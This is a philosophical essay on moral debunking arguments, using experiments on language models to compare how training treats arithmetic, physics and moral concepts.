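In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes training text roughly as the product of people whose beliefs and desires lead them to intend to communicate something, and then to write it. A model is given only the text, but it can predict the text better by inferring what the writer believed. Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets. The documents did not say which type of author had written them. After training a small model on them, Andreas could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through a document. When he set that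 state to the average for the first type of author, the model produced that type's propositions 89 percent of the time. Which propositions were true made no difference to the training.

Later work on larger models also supports the view that people's beliefs shape what they write, which in turn shapes what models learn. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on people's reactions shifted models towards the beliefs that would produce such reactions, such as the belief that one is worthless or lovable. The shift hardly changed when the researchers removed the test items most similar to the training text.

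A toy example shows how much work each link does. Take a large set of yes-or-no questions on some subject, half of which have the true answer "yes". The next word in the text is a writer's answer. Half the writers' beliefs are "yes" as well, and writers put down what they believe 90 percent of the time; otherwise they slip, joke or lie. Without any information about a question, a model's uncertainty about the next word is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss (0.693 nats, in the unit of the training loss). If it knows the writer's belief, its uncertainty falls to

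−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If the model is also given the true answer, its uncertainty stays at 0.47 bits, because the fact influences the word only through the writer's belief, which the model already has. Without the belief, the true answer helps predict the word only to the extent that writers tend to be right. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the true answer matches the written word with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty.

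| How often writers are right | Uncertainty given only the fact | Given only the belief | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 80% | 0.83 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The numbers would be the same whether the questions were about sums, orbits or which acts are wrong. Only the first column of results varies, depending on how often the writers are right. So training on text does not itself create an asymmetry between arithmetic and ethics. Any asymmetry existed before training, in how the facts reached the writers.

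Some research seems to suggest that truth plays a larger role. In many models, a single direction in the internal activations separates true statements from false ones, and it works for "2 + 2 = 4" as well as for "The capital city of France is Rome". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of how such a direction could arise. False statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that notices one falsehood can therefore expect another. They then trained very small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. If a share ρ of the pairs is correct, and there are very many possible answers, keeping track of which kind of pair it is lowers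 the loss by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

That is one bit when half the pairs are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The small models developed a direction for truth, but in this setting a "true" answer is just the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. A corpus in which most writers defended slavery could produce the same kind of direction, with the defence of slavery on the "true" side.

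The 2026 paper *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives a more direct case. Researchers trained models to accept any statement inside a special tag. On simple questions about statements the models had not met in training, the rate of belief rose from 9 percent to 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and to 86 percent after 10,000. The model's internal response to a false statement in the tag was more like its response to a belief implanted by training than to something it knew to be false. The original model had rejected the same statements, so a broad corpus can teach a model to recognise a falsehood, but further training on different text overrode what it had learned.

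The remaining link is the first, from fact to writer. In physics and medicine, this link is an ordinary causal one. Planets reflect light into telescopes, and doctors see smokers fall ill. Sometimes the link involves no belief, because automated processes produce part of the corpus, as Andreas notes, and a weather station can log a temperature that nobody reads. We have no comparable instrument for detecting wrongness, or for detecting numbers if they are abstract objects. People who count pebbles are responding to pebbles, and Clarke-Doane's reply about the lions applies to them unchanged. On the strict reading, then, this link separates the wrongness of cruelty more clearly from the inverse-square law than from 1 + 1 = 2.

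### Computing an answer or remembering it

One objection is that models do not have direct access to the writers' beliefs. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and no corpus contains the sum of every pair. A model that can add will predict the sums missing from its training data, which a model that has only memorised sums cannot do. So the ability to add lowers the loss, apparently because it gives true answers.

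Models do not always learn to compute. *Too Big to Think* (2025) found that smaller models had to extract the structure of a task, while larger ones tended to memorise the training data. One model solved every unseen single-digit problem of the kind 5 + 7. On inputs up to 19, it got none of the additions and only 4.75 percent of the subtractions right, so it had not learned a general procedure for adding. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) studied small models learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such models sometimes memorise the examples first and generalise only much later, which researchers call grokking. Consistent grokking began at around the model size where memorising and generalising took equal time. Whether a model learns to compute thus depends partly on its size and on how much data it has, neither of which has anything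 to do with whether the sums are true.

Still, a model that learns to add has an advantage, and a moral rule can give the same kind of advantage. Suppose that in a new story a boy shuts a kitten in a drone's cargo box to hear it cry. No earlier text describes this, so a model that had only memorised verdicts would have no basis for predicting what comes next. A model that has learned to recognise suffering inflicted for fun, and to expect people to condemn it, will predict the next paragraph well.

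The advantage of learning the rules may be larger for arithmetic than for ethics. The rule for addition gives an answer in every case, and writers depart from it only by mistake. Rules against causing pain have exceptions for dentists, and people argue about whether to make others for soldiers and prison guards. A model that knows a rule is left with 0.08 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no verdict if writers follow the rule 99 percent of the time, and 0.81 bits if they follow it 75 percent of the time. Learning arithmetic would then help a model more per question than learning ethics, but only because writers follow the rules of arithmetic more consistently.

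Writers can follow a rule consistently even when the claims they base on it are false, as in astrology. The rule that turns a birthday into a star sign covers every date, including dates that never appear beside a sign in the corpus. A model that has learned this rule and what astrologers say about each sign can predict a horoscope nobody has written yet, even though Leos are no prouder than anyone else. The defender of arithmetic will answer that people kept the rules of addition because those rules worked for counting pebbles and money, while astrologers never had to get anything right. That is a good answer, but it is again about what happened to the writers before the corpus existed.

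### Training that scores the outcome

Training on problems with checkable answers changes how the facts affect what a model learns. When a program works out a sum and rewards the model for matching it, the reward doesn't depend on what any writer believed. Even if everyone in the corpus had written "7 + 5 = 13", this training would push the model back towards 12. Developers could similarly score a model's predictions about orbits against the measured positions of planets. In these cases the facts do help explain what the model learned, so a debunker can point to a difference between these concepts and moral ones that comes from training itself.

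Even when a model is trained against an answer key, truth may not help explain what it learns. Many answer keys are lists that people wrote, and a model rewarded for matching an epidemiologist's answer about smoking is still learning what an epidemiologist believes. With human raters, it learns what the rater believes. The argument about the lions also applies to the checking program. The program compares strings of symbols that its circuits produced, and we can explain every reward it gives by describing the circuits, without supposing that there are any numbers. Someone who accepts Clarke-Doane's reply for the ancestors should accept it for the model too. Someone who rejects it, as Leng does, can say that the truths of arithmetic shaped the model through the checker. There is still no such checker for wrongness, and developers could not build one without first deciding which acts are wrong.

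## What experiments show training selects for in arithmetic, physics and morality

For algebra and planetary motion, researchers can write a corpus in which they know which statements are true, train a model on it, and test whether training favors statements because they are true. For morality, they have instead had to study which moral concepts models form and whether those concepts affect the models' answers.

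### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, equations and derivatives. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, and a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. The errors were random slips like this in some corpora, while in others they all followed a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 in the example. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so frequency and style could not favour the correct ones.

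Researchers usually measure such an advantage by checking whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose a model only copies frequencies, and gives half its probability to the right answer. If it can't tell which of 12 possible errors will appear, it divides the other half among them, and each gets about 4 percent. The right answer then beats any single error by 12 to 1, although training has given truth no advantage at all. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program behind the corpus could have made:

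share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + … + P(error N)]

A model that copies frequencies gets a share of exactly 50 percent, however many errors are possible. A share above 50 percent means the right answers did better than their frequency alone would explain.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share against random errors | Against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
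| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the right answers had a modest advantage over random errors. A second corpus, made with a different program, gave 59.4 percent at the same size. In a related test, the smallest models were so imprecise that they gave about a third of their probability to wrong answers even after training on a corpus that contained no errors. The low figures for smaller models therefore do not mean that they favoured errors.

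Against a consistent false rule, the right answers had no advantage at any size. The shares fall a little short of 50 percent largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7 to 49.3 percent. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the models favoured the false solution in most pairs: 72 percent when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and 90 percent when 80 percent did.

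Training did favour the right answers over one false rule, which added the same fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the later steps alone. Models with 86 million parameters preferred the right answers 55.6 percent of the time, and models with 3.5 million did so 62.6 percent of the time. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it would be too strong to conclude that training never favours a truth over a consistent error.

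Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, to find out what makes an error hard to dislodge. Each wrong answer missed the right one by an amount from a table of ten, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem, so a model could learn the pattern and predict the error. The right answers' share was then only 43 to 45 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent when the errors were random. It was 48 to 49 percent when the amount depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn. So the share depended on whether a model could predict the error from the problem. The figures below 50 percent are ambiguous, since the models may have moved towards the errors or may only have become less sure of the right answers. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still got about 65 percent when compared with only the one error that the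 pattern produced.

The paper's title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov's experiments failed to confirm. Lowering the loss amounts to finding a shorter encoding of the corpus, and one rule can encode all the correct solutions, while random errors have to be stored one at a time. Training might therefore favour truth because truth compresses better. If so, more complicated systems of error should do worse, and the first version of the paper reported that they did. When two false rules replaced one, with a random choice between them for each problem, the rate at which right answers beat a single error rose from 47 to 79 percent. But the right answers' share of the total probability hardly changed, going from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The apparent improvement came from splitting the errors' probability between two wrong answers. Making a single false rule store up to 64 constants did not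 raise the share either. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that training disfavours more complicated errors more strongly, and keeps compression only as an interpretation that the experiments did not measure.

These results support the parity argument's premise that the training objective rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. After training, a false rule of elementary algebra was about as strong as the true one, so a debunker can't claim that next-word prediction generally tends to find truth in mathematics but not in ethics.

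A debunker could rely more on the advantage that right answers have over random errors, because people's mistakes in arithmetic may be more scattered than their mistakes in ethics. Someone who adds 38 and 47 carelessly might write 75, 84 or 95, whereas the writers who defended slavery made much the same mistake and shared arguments for it. A sum also has any number of wrong answers, but "Is slavery wrong?" has only one, so everybody who gets it wrong gives the same answer. The right answer to a sum can therefore be the most common answer even when most writers get the sum wrong. This may be part of the reason why, at 86 million parameters, Krestnikov's models solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training with random errors and only 35.5 percent after training with a consistent false rule.

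Sums differ from moral verdicts in this way, but they also differ from some questions in science and mathematics. "Does smoking cause cancer?" also has only one wrong answer, which the tobacco industry gave consistently. The axiom of choice and its denial are equally consistent with the rest of set theory, and nothing in Krestnikov's results suggests that training would favour whichever is true.

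### How models add

Krestnikov measured only the probabilities that models gave to answers. Other researchers have examined models' internal activations to work out how they add. The best understood case is modular addition, the clock arithmetic of the grokking studies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a single layer learned to do it. The model represents each number as a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2. The model adds the angles by the formulas of trigonometry, such as

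cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and it does this on several circles at once, each with a different frequency.

Models trained on ordinary text seem to use a related method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve. To add two numbers, the models combine the numbers' positions on the helix to get the position of the sum. The researchers tested this by changing the models' internal values and observing the effect on the answers. The mechanism can also apply more generally than memorised sums. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a model used the same circuit for modular sums whether the problem gave the numbers directly or assigned them to variables first.

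On a rival account, models add by combining many rules of thumb. The evidence, described in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), comes largely from work that Nikankin and colleagues published in 2025. A small set of a model's neurons, the simple units that make up its layers, respond to particular arithmetical patterns. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it is even. Together they pick out the answer, though no single neuron does the sum. When researchers switch these neurons off, the model's arithmetic collapses while many of its other abilities remain mostly intact.

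Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain why models that can add still make mistakes. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model, 10,000 problems, each asking for the sum of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the carry into each column before writing the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the total coming into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with the unrounded total. If the true total is 0.98, a small disturbance can push the model's estimate above 1, which makes the digit one too high. A simple classifier could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the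 model wrote the wrong one.

So next-word training can produce a working procedure for addition, and not only mimicry. This does not show that the objective favours correct procedures, because a corpus in which every sum was one too high would presumably produce similar machinery that adds an extra one. The details of the machinery also depend on how people write numbers. Carrying belongs to column notation, and a model trained on Roman numerals would not need tens columns. Nobody thinks that this dependence discredits the model's sums. The same point matters for morality, where a similar dependence on the corpus can look more damaging than it is.

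### Orbits without gravity

In physics, researchers can generate training data from a known law. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each record. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

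Newton's law gives the gravitational force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. The examples gave the force on a planet at some points of its orbit, and the model had to predict the force at the others. A model that already relied on Newton's law to predict orbits should have needed few examples, but its predictions for our own solar system were poor.

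The researchers then fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas leave out distance, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When Vafa and colleagues applied the program to predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times, so the search program does not explain the wrong formulas.

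Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason for the failure. They trained models on records of games, and nearly all the models' top predictions were legal moves. They then fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real boards. The models had learned enough about the board to predict the next move but had lost distinctions that didn't affect that prediction. Training on orbits may likewise teach a model whatever helps it predict the next position, which need not include a general concept of force.

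Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the model and made three changes:

- Continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, nothing in the model indicated that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and the model learned this map of space only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
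- Noisy histories. With ordinary numbers, a small error in one prediction feeds into the next, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the model much less sensitive to its own errors.
- A short memory. They let the model use only the two most recent positions instead of a long history.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Their difference gives the planet's velocity, and gravity determines how that velocity changes. If the time step Δt is short, then

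next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

To predict well, a model that uses only two positions has to get the acceleration right, and therefore the force, because it can't trace out a whole orbit and continue the curve.

Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a linear rule could recover the force from the model's activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was about 0.999 for the model given two positions, but only about 0.9 for the model given a hundred. From the second model's activations, however, a linear rule could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with a score of about 0.998. That model had learned something like the astronomy of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It also predicted future positions more accurately than the model that had learned forces.

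This success came on a narrower test than the earlier failure. The stars in the original experiment had different masses, but Liu and colleagues used the same gravitational strength for every star, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They also showed only that the force can be read from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues had required the model to apply the right law to a new task.

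The physics results raise problems for both sides of the parity claim. Facts can shape the data without ensuring that a model's concept tracks them. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, Newton's law determined every number in the corpus, with no human writer in between, and the model still did not learn the law. A debunker who wants to spare physics therefore needs more than the point that physical facts shape the data while moral facts, if there are any, may not. But a concept that arises from prediction can still track the facts. Both teams trained their models only to predict the next position, and Liu and colleagues' short-memory model came to represent the right forces. No one could have told from the objective alone which model would succeed, so we should also be cautious about inferring from the objective that a model's moral concepts must fail.

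Vafa and colleagues compared their model's forces with a law they already knew, which gave them much better grounds for distrusting those forces than the model's training history would. Vavova asks debunkers to provide this kind of evidence of error.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Two 2026 papers look for moral concepts inside models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that says moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It examines 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Half are base models, trained only to predict text, and half are versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

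For each foundation, the researchers fed the models about 200 short scenarios in which somebody violates it, and recorded the internal activations. They averaged these and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of social convention, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline of social conventions. Some separations were weak, and the researchers report only that a direction ranked a relevant post above a baseline one more than 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Further training changed the directions but did not create them. For instance, it made the care direction more distinct in one Llama model and all five directions less distinct in one Qwen model.

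To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added multiples of them to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about how much weight it gives each foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The researchers also broke the directions down into narrower features. Some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Adding the ten features closest to a direction usually had a larger effect than adding the direction itself. Steering also shifted the models' answers about politics. As in studies of people, loyalty, authority and sanctity went together with conservatism.

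Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compares these directions in three smaller models from the OLMo family, adding liberty as a sixth foundation. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe defines a direction, and the similarity of two directions is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model had only a general detector for moral content, the cosines would be close to 1. If its representations of the foundations were unrelated, they would be close to 0. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions were distinct but related.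 Probes for six non-moral properties, such as tense and grammaticality, gave an average of 0.013, which corresponds to almost exactly a right angle.

Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the common element may not be specific to morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotional as well, and the study did not compare them with emotional sentences unrelated to morality, so all six probes may be picking up the model's general response to upsetting content. The average cosine also depends heavily on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six kinds of non-moral content with a single shared set of neutral sentences, it rose to 0.53, higher than the moral figure.

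Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, but the models did not group them this way. The most consistent pairing was between care and sanctity, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. However, the statistical test was too weak to rule out the predicted grouping. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of being a coincidence. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects corpus statistics, meaning which moral ideas tend to appear in similar contexts. This is plausible, since nobody labelled the training text by foundation and the common element appeared within the first few thousand steps of training. But Reblitz-Richardson inferred this from the models' structure and did not test whether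 changing the corpus would change it, and the three models had learned from similar text.

The dependence on corpus statistics gives a debunker only weak evidence that a model's moral concepts reflect how people talk about morality rather than morality itself, because a model's arithmetic also depends on corpus statistics. "12" follows "7 + 5 =" in most texts, and the carrying inside Qwen3-4B reflects the decimal notation that people use. A concept learned from patterns in text can be accurate if those patterns are accurate.

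A bigger obstacle to using these studies on either side of the debate is that their directions mark kinds of moral subject matter, and none is simply a direction for wrongness. A probe for care separates sentences about harm and kindness from neutral ones, and it could do this equally well in a model that approved of cruelty. The steering experiments come closer to moral judgment because they change how much weight a model gives to care, but they can't show how much weight care deserves.

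### Comparing the three subjects

Switching off a model's arithmetic neurons makes its sums less accurate. Krestnikov could likewise count errors because algebra determines which solutions are wrong, and Vafa and colleagues could reject five formulas because they had built Newton's law into the simulation. Weakening a model's care direction changes its moral answers, but we can't call them worse without relying on our own moral beliefs, because no one has a way to check them that both a debunker and a moral realist would accept.

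The lack of an answer key limits what experiments can establish about moral truth, but it doesn't mean that training treats moral text differently. Suppose researchers wrote a corpus in which every act appeared twice, judged once by a code that condemns cruelty and once by an equally consistent code that praises it. If Krestnikov's main result carried over, a model would give each code about half its probability. A debunker would take this as evidence that training doesn't select for the view that cruelty is wrong. Training didn't select for the rule that a(b + c) equals ab + ac either, and we don't doubt the distributive law for that reason. We conclude that a model is only as good as its corpus on this point, and then ask where the corpus came from.

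The experiments support the claim that training selects for the same thing in arithmetic, physics and morality. In each subject, training produced features that helped with prediction, and it did not reliably favor the truth when something else predicted equally well. The experiments give less support to the conclusion that debunking all three sets of concepts would be equally justified. That also depends on the quality of the corpus and on what other evidence people have about a model's answers, and both may still be better for algebra and physics than for ethics.

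### Small models and frontier models

The experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and often used simulated data. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. In the larger runs, the advantage of right answers over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, so there is no evidence here that scale alone produces a preference for truth. But those models were trained on less than half of their corpus.

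Real corpora also differ from Krestnikov's. Correct sums greatly outnumber incorrect ones in published text, so frequency alone would favour the correct ones. Real falsehoods also usually come with clues about their source, which Krestnikov removed on purpose. A pamphlet from a tobacco company differs from a medical journal in style and vocabulary, and a model that can tell them apart can learn what each kind of writer tends to say. A frontier model might therefore represent a consistent falsehood as the opinion of a certain group without giving it in its own answers. It is much less clear whether it does the same with a falsehood that nearly every writer accepts, which is the case a moral debunker cares about most.

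The physics experiments raise a different problem for frontier models, which can learn Newton's law of gravity from textbooks and do not have to discover it from lists of positions. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models from 2025. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas the search program found for them was Newton's law. But the prompt did not state that the values were forces, so the models may have known the law and failed to see that it applied. The test was small and better models have since replaced all three, so it does not settle what current models would do.

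Later training adds further uncertainty. Krestnikov's models and the orbit models learned only by prediction, but developers also train frontier models on human approval and on checkable problems. Training on checkable problems could remove a false rule that prediction had left in place. The moral studies included models with further training and found that its effects differed between model families. However, their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and their main test of behaviour was a questionnaire. A model that rates care highly on a questionnaire may still neglect it during a long task. Testing whether the same internal directions guide its behaviour then would require access to its activations, which the companies behind the most capable models seldom give to outsiders.

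## Whether the model's beliefs could easily have been false

Experiments with small models suggest that training selects for much the same thing in algebra, physics and morality. A debunker can still say that a model's moral beliefs, unlike its arithmetical ones, could be right only by luck. (A model's belief here is the answer it tends to give.) The philosopher Hartry Field proposed the general principle that our belief in a theory is undermined if it would seem a huge coincidence for our beliefs about the theory's subject to be correct. Clarke-Doane reads Street's argument from evolution as an application of this principle. Whether it undermines moral beliefs but not arithmetical ones depends on what makes a true belief a coincidence. Most explanations of this appeal to what the believer would have thought if things had been different.

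### Sensitivity and safety

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define two properties that a belief might need:

- A belief that P is sensitive if the believer would not still have believed P, using the same method, had P been false.
- A belief that P is safe if the believer could not easily have had a false belief about P, or about any proposition similar enough to P, using the same method.

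The phrase "using the same method" is there to handle an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she would have relied on their word instead of her eyes, so this doesn't count against the belief she formed by looking.

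The phrase "similar enough" covers cases in which a bad method gives a right answer. Suppose a diner calculates tips by unreliable rules that happen to be correct for 20 percent of $9.98. Those rules will always give the right answer for that bill, and the right answer could not have been different. The diner's belief is still unsafe, because the same rules give wrong answers for other bills.

### When the truth could not have been different

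Most philosophers think that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. Realists usually say the same of basic moral truths, which state what makes an act right or wrong. "Torturing an animal for fun is wrong" might be one. The argument for their necessity relies on supervenience, the principle that if an act is wrong, any act that matches it in every non-moral respect must be wrong too.

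On the standard semantics for counterfactuals, any belief in a necessary truth counts as sensitive, however the believer came by it. On this semantics, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. If P is necessary, there are no possible worlds where P is false, so "if P had been false, the believer would not have believed P" holds automatically.

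Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, show that automatic sensitivity does little to defend a belief. In their example, Lois has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true. She then learns that a hypnotist gave her the intuition after flipping a coin to decide between the conjecture and its negation. If the conjecture is true, her belief is automatically sensitive, but she should obviously give it up.

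Some philosophers allow impossible worlds, in which 1 + 1 is 0 or cruelty is not wrong. If we allow them too, we can ask whether we would have noticed the difference, and for basic moral truths the answer seems to be no. But Field made the same point about mathematics, arguing that our mathematical beliefs would have been exactly the same had the mathematical truths been different. Clarke-Doane extends the point to chairs. People would still have believed in chairs even if atoms arranged like a chair had failed to make up a chair, and nobody gives up that belief on learning this. Leng would resist the point about 1 + 1, since she thinks that if arithmetic had been different, facts about lions and pebbles would have been different too, but her argument does not obviously help with the axiom of choice.

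The same reasoning applies to a language model. If numbers are abstract objects, the training corpus would have been the same even if the truths about them had been different, and the model would have learned the same sums. The corpus would also have been the same if cruelty had not been wrong but had caused the same pain and anger. So sensitivity does not distinguish "cruelty is wrong" from "1 + 1 = 2", except perhaps on Leng's view.

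Judgements about particular acts are more sensitive to whether they are true. One example is the judgement that a boy acted wrongly when he shut a kitten in a drone's cargo box to hear it cry. His act would have been wrong unless something else about it had been different. For instance, he might have put the kitten there to shelter it from a storm. A model would probably have judged him differently if it had read that story instead, so its belief that he acted wrongly is sensitive, provided that its basic moral beliefs are true.

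### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane uses sensitivity and safety to defend morality against debunking. His principle of Modal Security says that evidence can undermine a belief only by giving some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. The principle fits the standard examples. For example, if I learn that I took a pill that unpredictably produces either a belief or its opposite, I should stop relying on the belief, because I could easily have believed the opposite.

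Clarke-Doane and Baras then argue that Harman's Thesis, the claim that we can explain our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them is true, cannot undermine those beliefs:

1. A true belief can be unsafe in two ways. Either the truth could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or the belief could easily have been different while the truth stayed the same.
2. Harman's Thesis gives no reason to think that the basic moral truths could easily have been different.
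3. It gives no reason to think that our basic moral beliefs could easily have been different, either. Debunkers often suggest that evolution made some of them inevitable.
4. It gives no reason to doubt that the beliefs are sensitive, unless we also doubt beliefs in necessary truths generally.
5. So, by Modal Security, it does not undermine them.

The argument concerns direct reasons for doubt. If something else discredited our moral beliefs, we would also have to doubt that they were safe, but only as a consequence. Clarke-Doane notes the irony that the better a debunker explains why we were bound to have certain moral beliefs, the safer those beliefs are, if they are true.

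A debunker can instead argue that human morality could easily have been different. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* reviews some relevant evidence. In one study, Indians treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventions. In another, people tended to think that whether even whipping and slavery are wrong depends on what authorities permit. This kind of evidence of variation does bear on safety, but Harman's Thesis is not a claim about how much our beliefs vary.

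The description of how training works has the same limitation. The loss rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true, but we can't infer from this whether a slightly different model would have condemned cruelty. If Modal Security is correct, a debunker has to compare models to find out.

### Stable beliefs with no connection to the truth

Korman and Locke think that a missing explanatory connection undermines a belief directly, however stable the belief is. In one of their examples, Jack believes that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes particle paths visible. He believes it because he heard it from some Martians, who said it only because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of physics could not easily have been different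 either. Jack's belief therefore could not easily have been false, but he should still drop it once he learns where it came from.

Clarke-Doane and Baras reply to similar cases by looking at the method that produced the beliefs. In one of their cases, a computer meant to identify primes gets stuck and calls every number prime, and the last ten numbers entered happen to be prime. The user could easily have entered a composite number and formed a false belief, so the user's ten beliefs were unsafe. We could similarly say that Martians who name particles by sound would mislead Jack about other streaks. More generally, Clarke-Doane and Baras argue that people think explanatory connections matter because beliefs without them are usually unreliable. For example, someone who hallucinates a glass of water has no connection to any water and will usually be wrong about it.

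They acknowledge that this reply has a weakness, since nobody has a settled account of what counts as the same method or a similar proposition. It will always be possible to describe how we form moral beliefs so that they count as unsafe, and also so that they count as safe if true.

Faraci (2019), in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, uses mathematics to argue that coincidence depends on explanation. Leo believes that 89 is prime because a normally reliable textbook includes it in a list headed "Some Prime Numbers". The list actually contains Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, and 89 happens to be prime as well. Lisa believes that 89 is prime because she has checked its possible factors. Only Leo is right by coincidence, though 89 could not have failed to be prime. A defender of safety can answer that Leo's list might have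 led him to believe that 55 or 144 is prime. But mathematicians also speak of coincidences between necessary truths, where nothing could have been different. Typing any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's number pad forwards and then backwards, as in 789987, always gives a number divisible by 37. A single proof covers all 16 cases, so this is no coincidence. It is a coincidence that two particular equations share the solutions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91, because nobody has a single explanation that covers both.

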